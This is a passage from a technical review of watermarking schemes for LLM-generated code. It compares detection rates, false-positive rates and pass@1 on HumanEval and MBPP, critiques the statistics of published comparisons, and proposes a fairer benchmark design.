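The pass rates are hard to compare too. SynMark lowered CodeLlama's score by 2.2 points and CodeTracer lowered OpenCoder's by 2.8. But CodeLlama solved far fewer problems without a watermark, so it lost 10% of its working programs, while OpenCoder lost about 4%. Claude Sonnet 4 failed only about six HumanEval problems without a watermark and ten with one, so the benchmark can barely distinguish good schemes from bad ones on a model this strong.

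### Why the rows don't line up

A detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 60% of watermarked programs while wrongly flagging 5% of unmarked ones. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same detector catches 33% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 12% at the 0.1% that Fernandez and colleagues used. Its AUROC is 0.91. If separate papers each reported one of these results, a reader could easily think they described different schemes.

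The operators also chose very different strengths. On HumanEval or its extended version, Kim and colleagues used a bias of 0.5, Gu, Du and Grundy used 2, and Xu and colleagues used 4. *TIDEmark* (2026) shows the effect of such choices. It marks text from diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. Under one of its settings, LLaDA-Instruct solved 30.5% of the HumanEval problems, and the detector caught 23.8% of the programs at a 5% false-positive rate. Under a rival scheme, dgMARK, the model solved 22.0% of the problems, but 81.1% of the programs were caught. These results can't be ranked until someone adjusts one scheme to match the other's detection rate or pass rate. Kim and colleagues' combined STEM score doesn't solve this, because it rates each scheme at a single strength.

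The papers also used different temperatures, which affect both detection and pass rates. Lee and colleagues ran StarCoder at 0.2, Lu and colleagues at 0.7, and Kim and colleagues ran their models at 1.

The tests also differ in how much code the detector sees. *Signature filtering* (2026) gives each model the first 30 tokens of a text and has it write the next 200, even on HumanEval and MBPP. Lee and colleagues report that human solutions in their Python benchmarks average 57 tokens. With the same surplus of green tokens per token, a 200-token sample has a z-score almost twice as high as a 57-token one. Reported lengths differ even for the same benchmark. The C++ solutions in HumanEvalPack average 100 tokens according to Lee and colleagues and 223 according to Kim and colleagues, who probably counted the task descriptions too.

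Some methods were also tuned or trained on the benchmarks used to test them, which can inflate their scores. Lee and colleagues used the benchmarks to choose among 15 combinations of green-list size and bias, or 60 for SWEET, which they also ran with four entropy thresholds. If all settings were equally good and each measurement had a random error of one point, the best of 15 would look about 1.7 points better than it was, and the best of 60 about 2.3. Gu and colleagues trained the small network behind Invisible Entropy on MBPP, one of the two benchmarks they tested it on.

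Most of the models are small or old, and every benchmark in the table consists of short, separate problems. If a watermark broke one function in a hundred, a model would fail one or two more HumanEval problems, a difference too small to notice. In a project with 50 new functions, there would be a 39% chance that at least one broke. The results in the table are also for unedited model output. Ordinary formatting and editing weaken these watermarks, so detection would be lower on code in use.

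### The same baseline in different hands

SWEET is a baseline in many of these papers, so its reported scores show how much a result depends on who runs the test. The results below are for HumanEval, except those from Kim and colleagues, who used HumanEval+. The last column gives the share of watermarked programs detected at a false-positive rate of at most 5%.

| Who ran SWEET | Model | pass@1, unmarked | pass@1, SWEET | AUROC | Caught |
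|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | StarCoder | 33.4% | 32.6% | 0.943 | 83.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 17.3% | 15.5% | 0.921 | 61.6% |
| Gu and colleagues (Invisible Entropy) | StarCoder | 33.4% | 30.1% | 0.944 | 78.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues (CATMark) | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | – | 81.1% | 0.945 | 67.7% |
| Guo and colleagues (CodeTracer) | OpenCoder-1.5B | 65.4% | 60.5% | 0.762 | 27.4% |
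| Kim and colleagues (STONE) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 59.5% | 57.4% | 0.710 | – |
| Lin and colleagues (Code Acrostic) | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 0.692 | – |
| Gu, Du and Grundy (SSG) | Llama-3-8B | 34.1% | 29.3% | – | 26.2% |

The comparisons use different models, some of which leave less room for a watermark than others. The researchers also ran SWEET in different ways. Lee and colleagues searched for its best settings, while Gu and colleagues averaged its results over several entropy thresholds. Guo and colleagues gave SWEET only a short window of text in the CodeTracer test, which they defend as a fair comparison with the other baselines.

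Two rows of this kind can also be less independent than they look. In the Invisible Entropy comparison, the pass and detection rates for the ordinary green list match those of Lee and colleagues to the last decimal on both HumanEval and MBPP, so Gu and colleagues probably copied them. Lee and colleagues had chosen that green-list setting because its AUROC was at least 0.9. Reaching that AUROC required a strong bias, which caused many programs to fail, so the setting is a weak baseline for comparing pass rates.

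Scores for the same method can even differ within a single paper. Kim and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.867 for SWEET on MBPP+ in their main results, but 0.679 as the starting point of their test on edited code. STONE has 0.982 in both places. If the lower figure is right, SWEET's lead over the plain green list on that benchmark disappears.

### What 164 problems can show

Suppose a model writes one program for each of HumanEval's 164 problems and solves 60% of them. The standard error of that pass rate is

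√(0.6 × 0.4 / 164) = 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 7.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 68%. For the difference between two such scores from separate samples, the margin is 10.6 points. Kim and colleagues' lead over SWEET on HumanEval+ is 1.3 points, and CodeTracer's lead over the more correct SWEET setting is 1.0. Both groups drew several programs per problem, so their margins are narrower, but the same differences would mean nothing with one program each.

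Lin and colleagues appear to have generated only one sample per problem, because each pass rate corresponds to a whole number of problems. The unmarked model solved 87, the ordinary green list 89, and SWEET and EWD 90 each. Lin and colleagues suggest that a mild watermark improves code by adding useful variety, but a lead of three problems is well within the margin of error.

Larger gaps do show real differences. *RMCW* tested four schemes on MBPP. Gumbel-max sampling, the green list and the paper's own scheme scored within about two points of each other, while PRC scored 13.3%, over 20 points lower. If the test used all 974 problems, the margin of error for a difference between two schemes is about four points, so the first three are effectively tied and PRC is clearly worse.

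A paired design narrows the margin by comparing marked and unmarked programs on the same problems. This helps because much of the uncertainty in a pass rate comes from which problems are in the benchmark. Suppose the model always solves some problems, never solves others, and has an even chance of solving each problem in the remaining third. Between two runs, about 27 of the 164 results would change by luck alone. If the unmarked run solves 98 problems, and the marked run fails 16 of those but solves 11 others, the marked pass rate is 3.0 points lower. Only the 27 changed results add noise, so the margin falls from 10.6 points to 6.2.

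Drawing ten programs per problem in each condition narrows the margin in this example further, to 2.0 points. Getting it down to one point takes about 39 programs per problem, close to the 40 that Lee and colleagues drew for HumanEval. Extra samples average out the luck on each problem, but they don't show how the watermark would do on other kinds of problem. Nemecek and colleagues removed still more noise by using the same random seed for marked and unmarked programs, which made many of the pairs identical.

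Averaging over repeated runs helps only if the runs differ. Gu, Du and Grundy report averages over five runs, but all their Llama pass rates on HumanEval correspond to whole numbers of the 164 problems, as a single run would give. They also list the same unwatermarked model at 34.1% in one table and 32.9% in another.

Detection scores also have a margin of error. By a standard approximation, it is about 0.05 either way for an AUROC of 0.75 measured on 164 marked and 164 unmarked programs. CodeTracer's 0.777 is therefore indistinguishable from SWEET's best score in the same test, 0.762.

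### False alarms on common code

Low false-positive rates are especially hard to measure on these benchmarks. One per cent of 164 human solutions is fewer than two programs, so one or two unusual programs determine the detection threshold. Even if a detector flags none of the 164, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.8%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 distinct programs with no false alarms.

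The choice of unmarked code matters as much as the amount. *WaterMod* (2025), a green-list scheme that colours tokens by their rank in the model's scores, computes its AUROC against human-written text, as Kim and colleagues do. Models write differently from people, so part of the measured difference may come from style rather than the watermark. Style may also explain why Gu, Du and Grundy's detector flagged so much of Llama's unmarked code, including 29.7% of its MBPP programs at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. People who use an unmarked model would face most of these false alarms.

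False alarms on code also come in groups. People write identical loops, import lists and input checks much more often than identical paragraphs, and a detector with a fixed key gives identical programs identical scores. Suppose 60 of 200 students on a course hand in the same short function, and the detector's false-positive rate is 1%. The detector would flag all 60 with about one key in a hundred and none of them with the others. The rate averaged over keys is still 1%, so it doesn't show the risk of falsely flagging 60 students at once.

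Repetition within a file has a similar effect. Lu and colleagues calculate false-positive rates by assuming that each token's colour is independent, and argue that this is reasonable because the green list changes with the preceding tokens. But if every line in a file appears four times, each token's colour is counted four times, which doubles the spread of the z-scores. A threshold of 4 then wrongly flags about 2.3% of unmarked files instead of 3 in 100,000. Counting each repeated stretch only once fixes this, but discards three quarters of the tokens.

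Multi-bit schemes can also produce false positives. Guan and colleagues found none for CodeIP on human code. They reason that unmarked code gives each of about a million possible messages with equal probability, so the chance of reading the right one is below one in a million. That holds if the checker looks for one particular message. If a vendor uses 1,000 messages and accepts any of them, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. A common snippet also gives the same message every time, so a false match would recur wherever people write that snippet.

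At a fixed false-positive rate, the fewer watermarked files a detector catches, the larger the share of its flagged files that are unmarked. Suppose 100,000 of a million files carry a watermark. A detector that catches 40% of the marked files at a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 40,000 marked files and 9,000 unmarked ones, so 18% of the flagged files would be unmarked. If it caught only 2%, roughly what Nemecek and colleagues' results imply for SynthID-Text on short programs, it would flag 2,000 marked files and the same 9,000 unmarked ones, raising that share to 82%.

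### What a fair comparison would need

Nemecek and colleagues point out that the existing benchmarks disagree on metrics, text lengths and false-positive rates, so the same watermark could pass one and fail another. A test that ranked schemes for code would fix those things first:

1. **Equal detection strength.** The testers tune every scheme on separate problems until its detector catches the same share of marked programs, say half, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They set the threshold on unmarked code from both people and the same model. If a scheme can't reach that share on single functions, they score groups of programs together for all the schemes.
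2. **Matched outputs.** The model writes a marked and an unmarked program for each problem from the same prompt, temperature and random seed. It does this many times per problem and with several keys, because one unlucky key can look like a flaw in the scheme.
3. **A seed control.** The model also writes a second unmarked program from a different seed, as in the test by Nemecek and colleagues.
4. **Separate failure counts.** The testers record how many programs fail to parse, how many crash and how many return a wrong answer.

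The last requirement matters because two schemes can lose the same three points through different kinds of failure. Software can catch a program that doesn't parse and ask the model again before the user sees it, but if a program returns a wrong answer, the user may not find out until later. The main results in the table don't separate these two kinds of failure.

The problems should also include changes to existing projects, and the comparison should use a current model and include a detection test that doesn't use the prompt. Only the vendors can produce the matched outputs for Claude and Gemini. Nemecek and colleagues note that doing so requires a single configuration setting, and conclude that the evidence is missing because of a decision rather than its cost.
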